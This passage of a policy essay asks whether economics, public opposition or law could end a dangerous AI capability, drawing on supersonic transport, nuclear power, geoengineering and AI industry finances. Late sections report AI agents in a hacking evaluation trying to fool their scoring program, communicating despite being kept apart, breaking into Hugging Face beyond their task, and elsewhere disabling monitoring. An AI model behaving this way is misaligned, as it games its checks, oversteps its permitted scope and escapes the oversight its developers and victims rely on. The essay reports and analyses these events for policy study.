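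Dafoe replies that close study is a poor way to detect competition, because wars are rare in any one place and decade but common over centuries. He also thinks people who want to change history need to know where competition will cancel out their efforts. Both sides could be right about different timescales. But because leaders act on imagined threats, a determined defender of Dafoe's theory could explain almost any decision to adopt a technology as a response to competition. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

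His theory is therefore most convincing for technologies that decide wars or markets. Supersonic airliners did neither, so they barely test his claim.

### The evidence for restraint

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Grace works at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution or ethical concern, including genetically modified food, fracking and human cloning. She writes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

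Human genetic engineering is the hardest item on Grace's list for Dafoe's theory to explain. It could make a country more competitive, but hardly any country pursues it, and governments held back without needing an explicit agreement. The Chinese authorities imprisoned a man who had edited the genes of babies there. A defender of the theory could reply that the advantage would take a generation to appear and that nobody yet knows how to produce it reliably.

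Grace also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people assume, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. At the start of that period, about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. Penicillin did arrive in the end, as Bostrom would expect, but the 11-year delay mattered a great deal to people who died in the meantime. Grace complains that people who think about AI tend to treat any delay short of forever as worthless.

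Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected many more examples. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he lists nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, and a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed but nobody built, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas's working list has about 160 candidates, though he warns that many need much more investigation.

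His strongest example is nuclear weapons, because they plainly matter in war. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Some of those states could rely on an ally's bombs, which made it easier to forgo their own. The capability still exists because a few states went ahead, so a weapon may not disappear even if most potential builders decline it.

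### Did anyone resist a temptation?

A list of unbuilt technologies proves little by itself, because some may be technologies that nobody wanted. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts only cases where someone could expect substantial value from pursuing a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. A company that drops a product for fear of being sued doesn't qualify, since the lawsuit would harm the company itself.

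AI Impacts' list of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, does not include supersonic transport, and most of the history of supersonic transport would not qualify. British Airways retired Concorde for commercial reasons. Congress did consider noise when it stopped funding the Boeing 2707, but by then Boeing would not put its own money into production, so there was no obvious profit to give up.

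The overland ban comes closer, but it is at best a partial pass. Boeing's managers had thought they could sell 700 more aircraft without the ban, and the government gave up those sales largely to spare people on the ground. Yet the aircraft cost so much to run that it might have lost money over land as well. The people on the ground were also voters, so politicians who ignored them would have risked their seats.

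Heninger, who also wrote the group's survey of overhang, studied three cases in which the sums were much larger.

Some countries accept net costs of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year to avoid nuclear power, along with thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Nuclear plants cause little air pollution, so countries that burn coal instead harm their citizens' health.

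Nuclear accidents turned local opposition into national policy. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the United States did not commit to a new reactor for nearly three decades, and Sweden voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power. Italy halted its programme in 1987 after a referendum prompted by the Chernobyl disaster, as the Tony Blair Institute's *A new nuclear age* recounts.

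Elsewhere, governments kept nuclear power legal but made it expensive. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that American safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, the cost per kilowatt fell by a roughly constant fraction with each doubling of total nuclear capacity. After that, engineers had less chance to learn how to build cheaply because there were fewer new plants and fewer small experiments, and the high costs discouraged further orders.

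The Cato Institute's *Next nuclear renaissance* gives less support to people who blame fear and regulation. The revival of nuclear building that forecasters predicted about two decades ago produced few orders, and all of them went badly wrong. As with the 2707, it is hard to tell whether the technology was always too expensive or rules made it so. AI Impacts considers public support for the current safety rules a grave mistake, so in its view strong restraint did harm here.

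**Geoengineering.** Aircraft could cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere. This would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, according to Heninger's study of geoengineering, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). A single large country could expect at least tens of billions of dollars in benefits. No large country has tried it, because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small.

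Opponents have kept that research from happening. Most climate scientists oppose it, which makes funding scarce, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. They object partly because nobody has shown the experiments to be safe, but it is hard to show that without running some of them.

This restraint has weakened. Scientists largely avoided studying solar geoengineering until 2006, when an influential paper broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, writes that the idea has moved from the margins and become more visible and contested. Geoengineering Monitor, which opposes the technology, reports in *Geoengineering the stratosphere* that a British government agency has set up a £57 million research fund. The temptation to use geoengineering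 is also not yet at its strongest, because most of the benefit lies decades ahead. AI Impacts is not surprised that nobody has deployed it yet, and finds the lack of research more significant.

**Human challenge trials.** In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they infect volunteers deliberately, which can give an answer sooner. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after ordinary trials had led to several approved vaccines. AI Impacts puts the loss at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. These figures are very rough, and the group's summary of the case gives only "many thousands" of lives and "billions or trillions" of dollars.

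The obstacle was mostly institutional. Ethics committees (institutional review boards in the United States) must approve medical experiments on people. They can expect blame if a volunteer dies, but little credit if a trial succeeds and no blame if patients die while a vaccine is delayed. A company that ignored them would probably have lost its standing in medicine. Still, researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, so the practice was restricted but not banned.

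Besides the ethical difficulties, challenge trials faced many technological barriers, according to *Pandemic clinical trials*, a review of how researchers tested the covid vaccines. The final stage of testing took about four months to produce results for the leading vaccines, and a challenge trial could have saved only part of that time.

### Who would have gained?

All three estimates mostly measure what society lost, but the test requires someone who could have kept a good part of the gain. A vaccine maker would not have earned a trillion dollars by finishing a month earlier, and a power company isn't paid for the lung disease it prevents. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and it cannot tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

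Governments partly answer this doubt because they spend money to improve public health and economic growth. A health ministry had reason to want vaccines sooner even if Pfizer gained little. But officials are blamed more for approving something harmful than for rejecting something useful, so they may turn down a benefit to the public that they would have accepted for themselves.

### A pause that worked and a treaty that didn't

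Scientists themselves started the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research because they feared that combining DNA from different organisms could create dangerous microbes. At the Asilomar conference in California, they agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Grace notes that the subsequent guidelines prohibited certain experiments altogether. The US government later relaxed many of the rules as experience showed the work was safer than scientists had feared, but the practice of reviewing risky experiments continued.

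The scientists gave up little, because they delayed their work by months and then resumed it. By 1982 American patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. Most of the laboratories also depended on the same public funders, who could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. The guidelines restricted how people used the capability, and they probably lasted because they still allowed the useful work.

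Biological weapons are a harder case. The United States renounced them in 1969, and in 1972 it signed a convention with Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries that banned their development, production and stockpiling. The convention had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. AI Impacts gives this as its best example of a government doing something widely considered unethical because it thought it could get away with it.

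Dafoe's theory would explain Soviet behaviour well, since Soviet leaders feared that their rivals were cheating too. It explains the American decision less well, because the United States gave up a class of weapons without a way to check that its main enemy had done the same, though it could take that risk because it still had nuclear weapons.

The table compares the five cases on the conditions that made it easier for Congress to cancel the 2707.

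| | Nuclear power | Geoengineering | Challenge trials | Recombinant DNA | Soviet biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor returns | Disputed | For society, no; for one country, less clear | For companies, probably; for society, no | No | Doubtful military value |
| Harm the public could perceive | Yes, after accidents | Mostly hypothetical | Yes, from past medical scandals | Mostly hypothetical | No, the programme was secret |
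| Veto point | Governments and voters | Research funders, but nobody above a determined state | Ethics committees | Research funders | None outside the Soviet leadership |
| Adequate substitute | Other power sources | Cutting emissions, more slowly | Ordinary trials, more slowly | Safer versions of the experiments | Nuclear weapons |
| Few producers | Yes | Few have tried, but many states could | A few vaccine makers | Few laboratories at first | Few states, but sites were easy to hide |
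| Little lost if rivals go ahead | Mostly | Yes, apart from control over the climate | Yes, others could use the results | Yes, for a short pause | Soviet leaders seem to have thought not |
| What happened | Some countries stopped, others kept building | No deployment, research now growing | Rare and late | Brief halt, then lasting rules | Secret violation of a treaty |

Restraint evidently didn't require public alarm. Scientists led the resistance to geoengineering research and the pause in DNA work before most people had heard of either. Restraint also doesn't seem to require that a technology have poor returns to society. But in the four cases where restraint held for some time, somebody was able to refuse, and the people who held back had little to fear from others going ahead. Neither was true of the Soviet programme. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but Dafoe's theory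 would predict this pattern.

### Why the record is hard to read

Maas thinks that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because historians can count the weapons that armies used, but a proposal that died in committee may leave behind only a memo. His own list includes only publicly documented cases, so it omits secret projects that governments quietly dropped.

Motives are also hard to establish in hindsight. Once a technology has gone unbuilt for decades, people tend to assume that it would never have worked and that its sponsors knew this. Maas thinks this assumption hides cases in which officials worried about risks, treaties or their country's reputation, but he accepts that some sponsors did stop because they thought a project would fail or cost too much.

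Neural networks, the basis of current AI models, attracted little support for much of the late twentieth century. Maas suggests that early funding and hardware favoured a rival approach based on explicit rules, and that this may have delayed neural networks by decades. If so, people held back a valuable technology without meaning to. Dafoe thinks the main ideas had to wait until computing was cheap enough to make them useful, in which case there was little to hold back before then.

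The choice of cases creates a bias in the opposite direction. AI Impacts looked for possible cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching what others had written, then chose "a promising potential example" to study. That is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint happens. To measure that, researchers would need a list of tempting technologies drawn up before the outcomes were known, so that they could count how many were built. Neither Maas nor AI Impacts has such a list. Weapons historians who study only arms races have the reverse bias, because they leave out cases of restraint.

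Most of the pauses also haven't lasted long. None of the three that Heninger studied began before 1964, and the taboo on geoengineering research lasted about 30 years. Such short pauses are almost no evidence against Bostrom's conjecture, which covers the whole future. They are more useful to a government that wants to know whether it could hold back a technology for 20 years while researchers work on defences.

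### Why Maas expects AI to be harder

None of these technologies closely resembles AI, but the comparison can still be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that much of their value did not depend on a close likeness. For example, it is useful to learn that a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI.

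Maas argues that the history should make people less pessimistic about restraint, but he expects AI to be a difficult case. Several features that helped people abandon earlier technologies are weak or missing in AI. Some of those earlier projects took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime. A nuclear-powered aircraft is worth nothing until it flies, so a government that loses patience loses little by cancelling it. AI developers, however, can sell each model while they work on the next.

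Earlier projects also often belonged to a single institution that could end them on its own, and the public strongly disliked some of them. Maas thinks both are less true of AI. He is no more hopeful about an international ban, because AI lacks many of the features that made certain weapons possible to ban. Governments would have to negotiate, monitor and enforce limits on a fast-moving technology with many peaceful uses.

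AI Impacts adds several reasons why AI may be harder to stop. A taboo works best on a young field, but thousands of people have already built careers in AI. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, but they may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine. Companies can also keep more of the value from AI than from geoengineering or nuclear power, so they have a stronger incentive to build it.

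Partial restraint may also achieve less with AI than with nuclear power. A country that builds half as many nuclear power stations has about half as much waste to deal with. But if a single AI system could cause a global disaster, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough. Partial restraint would still help with some dangerous capabilities. A hundred criminals with a good hacking model, for example, would presumably do more damage than ten.

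Grace answers part of this pessimism by arguing that competition pushes people towards technologies they expect to benefit from, and that an AI system its makers could not control might be worthless to them. If they understood that, they would not be tempted to build it. Grace acknowledges that they might not understand it. They might also care more about a chance of scientific glory than about a distant risk. Her answer also doesn't cover a model that breaks into computers exactly as its owner intends, because the owner gains while strangers bear the harm. A government that gives up such a model also has to wonder whether its rivals have done the same.

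## Could high costs end a dangerous AI capability?

Concorde was expensive to develop, and each seat cost about four times as much to fly as a seat on a 747. A frontier AI model is also expensive to develop, but each use after that is cheap, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Losses like those that discouraged a second generation of supersonic airliners are therefore less likely to end an AI capability that already exists, although a shortage of money could delay new ones.

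### Expensive to train, cheap to use

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, according to estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. These figures cover only the final run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about 10 per cent going to final runs for models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research and generating training data.

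A developer can spread the cost of building a model over every use. If a company spends $5 billion on a model that answers a trillion questions, development adds half a cent to each answer. Running the model (inference) also takes chips and electricity every time, much as each flight takes fuel. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen on six standard tests. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, so work that cost $1,000 would have cost $25 a year later. The rate varied from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The fastest falls were recent, and Epoch was unsure they would last.

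*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of a token, the fragment of text by which developers charge, fell more slowly. It dropped about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Both studies used prices, which are an imperfect guide to costs because a company can lower them by accepting a smaller profit or a loss.

The best models have not clearly become cheaper. Du found almost no trend in the price of flagship models. This is because many of them now work through a problem at length before answering, and such models cost 31.5 times as much on average as others. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that hard tasks will therefore carry a lasting cost for each use. According to a reply published by Epoch AI, these costs can be significant at first but probably won't last, because the price of reaching any given level of ability drops so fast.

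If that reply is right, high running costs might keep a new dangerous capability away from most people for a year or two, until those costs fell. Concorde's operators saw no similar fall, because the drag of supersonic flight, and so the fuel needed to overcome it, was much the same in 2003 as in 1976.

### Who pays for AI

Congress ended the Boeing 2707 by refusing to renew its funding. No single funder could end AI development this way. Private companies provide most of the money through profits, borrowing and share sales.

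Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plan up to $828 billion in capital spending in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). That is close to the roughly $1 trillion the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year. The four biggest data-centre operators spent just over $200 billion in 2024 (Fortune, 2026).

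Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed over $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Of this, $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, some of which have nothing to do with data centres.

The spending has pushed free cash flow below zero at Alphabet and Meta, which Stanciuc describes as two of the most profitable firms in history. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for buildings and equipment. In the third quarter it was also negative at Amazon and SpaceX, which left Microsoft as the only one of the five big spenders with positive free cash flow. On 30 October, worries about the spending helped to cut more than $1 trillion from the value of companies in the Nasdaq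 100 share index, though a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed.

Investors can make AI more expensive to finance, but a great many of them would have to act to do what Congress did with one vote. A company with large profits can also ignore its share price for some time. Long contracts make it harder to stop too, because a company that has signed a 30-year lease owes the rent whether or not it still wants the building. The Concorde treaty bound British ministers in a similar way, though a company can renegotiate a lease or go bankrupt.

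### What the leading developers earn

Customers provide a growing share of the money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). By the end of October, its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's run rate was about $70 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*.

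The two figures are not fully comparable because, when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). By You and Bye's count, the combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The autumn figures add up to about $150 billion.

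High revenue has not yet made Anthropic reliably profitable. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to the cost of renting computing power at short notice. The company has also signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its entire current annual revenue.

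### Is the spending a bubble?

People who think high costs could end a dangerous AI capability point to the gap between spending and income. The consultants Bain & Co estimated that the data centres would need $2 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2030 to pay for themselves, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, a review of the 2025 boom. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market in mid-2026. Revenue would have to grow tenfold in about four years, or by almost 80 per cent a year. Anthropic's growth had already slowed by the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

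AI chips also lose their value quickly, so their owners can't wait decades for demand to catch up. Much of the expected income depends on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies have yet to fulfil, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. If either stopped paying, its suppliers could be left with the data centres they had built for it. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off.

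Defenders of the spending can reply that the two developers have so far grown much faster than 80 per cent a year. In April even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares the present to the early years of the company's cloud business, which spent heavily before customers arrived and now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter. But The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* points out that building the cloud business cost a fraction as much.

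You and Bye add that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have not yet adopted them. They leave open whether the recent surge in revenue will last. It may be due in large part to AI coding systems becoming good enough to sell widely, and nobody knows how many more advances like that will come.

There is now good evidence that people will pay for AI, but much less evidence that they will pay enough to justify $3 trillion of commitments. But whether investors get their money back matters less to the future of a dangerous capability than one might expect. Concorde flew for 27 years even though Britain and France never recovered what they spent on it.

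### If the money ran out

If investors lost confidence and AI companies could no longer borrow or sell shares, training of new frontier models would probably suffer most, because developers have to pay for it before they have anything to sell. According to The Decoder, Anthropic and OpenAI were burning through more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training, when their combined revenue was about $70 billion a year. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's strategy required near-constant fundraising. Without new money, both companies would have to cut experiments and postpone larger training runs until sales covered the cost.

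Some training would continue even if several leading AI developers failed. Microsoft made nearly $134 billion in profit in its latest fiscal year, more than 25 times what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Bankrupt companies would also have to sell or rent out their chips cheaply, which would help the remaining developers. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so other organizations would still have much of the hardware. Governments might also pay for models they considered important to national security. No private investor rescued the Boeing 2707, but it offered a potential rescuer far less than AI would.

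Models that developers had already trained would be much harder to stop. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If customers were willing to pay $2 billion a year to use it, the builder would lose a lot of money, but a new owner who had bought it cheaply could make a profit. Similarly, British Airways kept flying Concorde after the government had written off the purchase cost.

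The data centres would run down as their chips failed and nobody replaced them, but that could take years. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million AI agents (frontier models carrying out tasks on their own) at the same time. A tenth of that capacity would be enough to do a lot of harm.

Bankruptcy could even make some models less secure. A model's weights are a valuable asset, and creditors might sell them to a buyer who is less careful about who uses them. A company short of money might also cut the staff who protect the weights from theft.

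A collapse would not affect the copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. New releases might become rarer, since a developer that gives its weights away needs another source of income. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A profitable parent company or the Chinese state could still keep paying for new models.

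A funding collapse could therefore delay future capabilities, perhaps by several years, and give people more time to prepare, but most existing capabilities would stay in use.

### Can a single capability be uneconomic?

AI as a whole could be profitable even if one dangerous capability was not. Boeing could drop the 2707 and keep selling the 747 because each aircraft had its own factory tools, engineers and budget. A general AI model, however, has one training budget for nearly everything it can do.

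Programming and hacking take much the same skill, so an AI company's revenue from programming pays for both abilities, even if hacking brings in no money. The company would save almost nothing by giving up the hacking ability, and might have to spend more to remove it or to stop customers from misusing it.

Poor returns could do more to stop a capability that needs its own expensive inputs. Suppose a model could help design a dangerous virus only after training on years of costly laboratory measurements. If those measurements had no other use, a commercial developer would have little reason to buy them. This protection would weaken if drug companies wanted the same data, or if general models became good enough to help design the virus without it.

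Companies do withdraw AI products that cost too much to run. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it warned that it might stop offering the model to software developers because it needed so much compute. It charged them $150 per million output tokens. In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1, which cost $8 per million output tokens and, according to the company, performed as well or better on many important tasks. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers that July.

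OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4.5 partly because a cheaper model did most of the same work. Some developers had preferred GPT-4.5's writing and humour, which OpenAI promised to carry over into later models. One harmless model with a replacement ready can't show what would happen to every capability, but the case is a reason to treat a model's high price as weak evidence that its abilities will disappear.

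Attackers also have to pay for compute. Suppose an automated attempt to break into a company's network uses $1,000 of compute and one attempt in 100 succeeds. Each success then costs $100,000 on average, so a criminal would lose money on any victim worth less than that. If the price of an attempt fell tenfold in a year, which is close to the slowest rate Epoch AI found in its six tests, a success would cost $10,000 and many smaller companies would become worth attacking. An intelligence service that wanted one particular network might have paid $100,000 even before the price fell.

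## Could public opposition and law stop a dangerous AI capability?

Governments can ban something that people would gladly pay for, so voters, legislators or courts could still stop a profitable AI capability. The campaign against sonic booms grew because people under a flight path could hear the harm and knew what had caused it. The closest match in AI is the data centre, a building full of computers where companies train and run their models. But its neighbours object to the building itself, and most would object just as much if its computers were used for something other than AI.

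### Opposition to data centres

People near a data centre may have to live with its noise and emissions, and they worry about how much water and electricity it will use and who will pay for the new infrastructure. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that American communities passed more than 300 temporary or permanent bans on data centres between 2023 and the end of June 2026. They passed the vast majority in 2026, mostly in the Midwest and South. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) counts at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans passed or proposed in California between June and late October.

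New York went further with the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). Governors and lawmakers elsewhere have hesitated to copy it, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

Voters have been less hesitant. Greenwood (2026) reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that by 4 November they had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control. On 9 November the city council of Edmond, a suburb of Oklahoma City, where the 1964 sonic boom tests took place, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium until the end of June 2027.

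Local bans on data centers have delayed surprisingly little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. That is 6 per cent, or about three weeks of construction at the 2027 rate.

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives figures that look more serious. Cancellations of data centres doubled, and developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter of 2026. The two counts can both be right. A company may cancel a project without a ban, because it can't get power or finance or because it expects a fight. Many towns have also banned data centres before anyone proposed one. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion to build and equip a gigawatt, $64 billion would pay for about 1.7 gigawatts.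 If the $64 billion excludes chips, the lost capacity would be considerably larger.

### Does the opposition reach the models?

A town that turns down a data centre does not control what AI models can do, because the developer can build in another county or country and train the same model there. Many of the bans are temporary, and communities use them to rewrite their rules and negotiate benefits, so some will eventually approve data centres on better terms. A ban on new data centres also leaves the existing ones running, along with every model that companies have already trained.

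Opposition to data centers could matter more if it spread. If many states followed New York and companies couldn't build them fast enough abroad, compute would become scarcer and more expensive. Developers would have to train smaller models or serve fewer customers. Airport noise limits put similar pressure on Boeing's 2707.

Even if protests against data centres caused a compute shortage, it would affect hospitals and schools as well as a developer training a better hacking model, and the developer might well be able to pay more. The protesters might also stop once their local complaints were resolved. The Coalition Against the SST wanted to stop an aircraft, but people who want a quieter neighbourhood and a lower electricity bill can get both if a data centre installs better fans and its own power station, whatever the data centre is used for.

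### Harms that nobody hears

The dangerous capabilities themselves give people much less to react to. A company that loses its customer records may discover the theft months later, and may never learn whether the thief used an AI model, let alone whose. If a model helped someone design a biological weapon, the public would see no sign of it until that person used the weapon. Automated AI research may injure nobody directly, and faster progress is hard to see. The ozone argument against supersonic airliners also gave people little they could see, and it never led to a ban.

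People can still oppose a harm they have not felt. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But Gallup did not ask about a particular rule, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. The ballot measures are better evidence of what people will act on, and each concerned a building in the voters' own town.

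### An incident in place of a boom

A dramatic incident might make an abstract danger obvious, as the sonic boom did. The best test of this so far came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models.

OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

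Many of the agents had received tasks that were, by mistake, impossible. They looked for a way to fool the program that scored them and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. They recognised that this was outside their task and did it anyway. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

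One of the investigators called the break-in "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get", in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. By September, AI executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying of the two companies that "Neither company is acting responsibly". It is hard to tell how much the break-in contributed to this, since many of these people were already worried.

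The incident was a good substitute for the sonic boom in one important respect, because it had an identifiable victim and culprit, which most AI harms lack. But it happened once, to another AI company, and hardly anyone outside the industry felt it, whereas Oklahoma City had 1,253 booms in six months. OpenAI also kept developing more capable models. By November it had published measurements for GPT-6.2 Astra and for a stronger model it had not released.

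The public also depended on OpenAI for most of the evidence. Residents of Oklahoma City could hear sonic booms for themselves, but the investigators needed more than a thousand transcripts from OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators said the text noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) drew attention to what the company still had not disclosed.

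### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, NPR). Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

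The suit accuses OpenAI of public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably harms the community, such as blocking a road or filling a district with smoke. This is about as close as the law comes to treating a hacking model as a harm to the public, like a sonic boom. Criminal hacking law fits less well because it generally requires that a person meant to break in, and the agents seem to have acted without anyone telling them to.

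OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Whether or not this works as a defence, it counts against relying on lawsuits if it is true, because an order against one developer leaves the others free to continue. The suit could still give a court the power to block OpenAI, and a win for the plaintiffs might frighten its competitors into taking better precautions. Neither would mean abandoning the capability, since a developer can contain its tests better and keep training models that can hack.

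The case could also make future incidents harder to detect. Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. Wijk and colleagues worried that their investigation might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and a lawsuit would discourage them much more. An airline could not hide a sonic boom, but an AI company can keep quiet about what its agents do unless the law requires it to report.

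### What existing laws forbid

Three laws deal with advanced AI models directly. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December.

| Law | What brings a system or model under it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | The purpose of the system | Certain uses, and the sale of systems for them |
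| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | Usually, more than 10^25 operations in training | The sale of a product in the EU, if regulators demand its withdrawal |
| California | More than 10^26 operations in training | Nothing directly; developers must publish safety plans and report incidents |
| New York | More than 10^26 operations in training | Nothing directly; similar duties to California's, from January 2027 |

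In 2024 the EU prohibited AI practices including scoring citizens on their social behaviour, reading employees' emotions at work, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. These are bans on a use, much like the American rule against flying civil aircraft above Mach 1. A company can still train a model capable of all of these practices and sell it for something else. The list doesn't include hacking, biological weapons or automated AI research.

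The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models come closer. Developers must test their most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can require them to restrict or withdraw a model within the EU. The Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. It also exempts military and national security uses, as the American speed limit did.

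The two American laws rely on disclosure. In California, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how it assesses catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each, which is about what Anthropic took in every six and a half minutes at its October run rate.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final version dropped the ban and closely followed California's law.

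None of these laws bans developing a dangerous capability. They could still make a later ban easier, because a government that receives incident reports has some idea of what to ban.

### Limits on inputs and limits on ability

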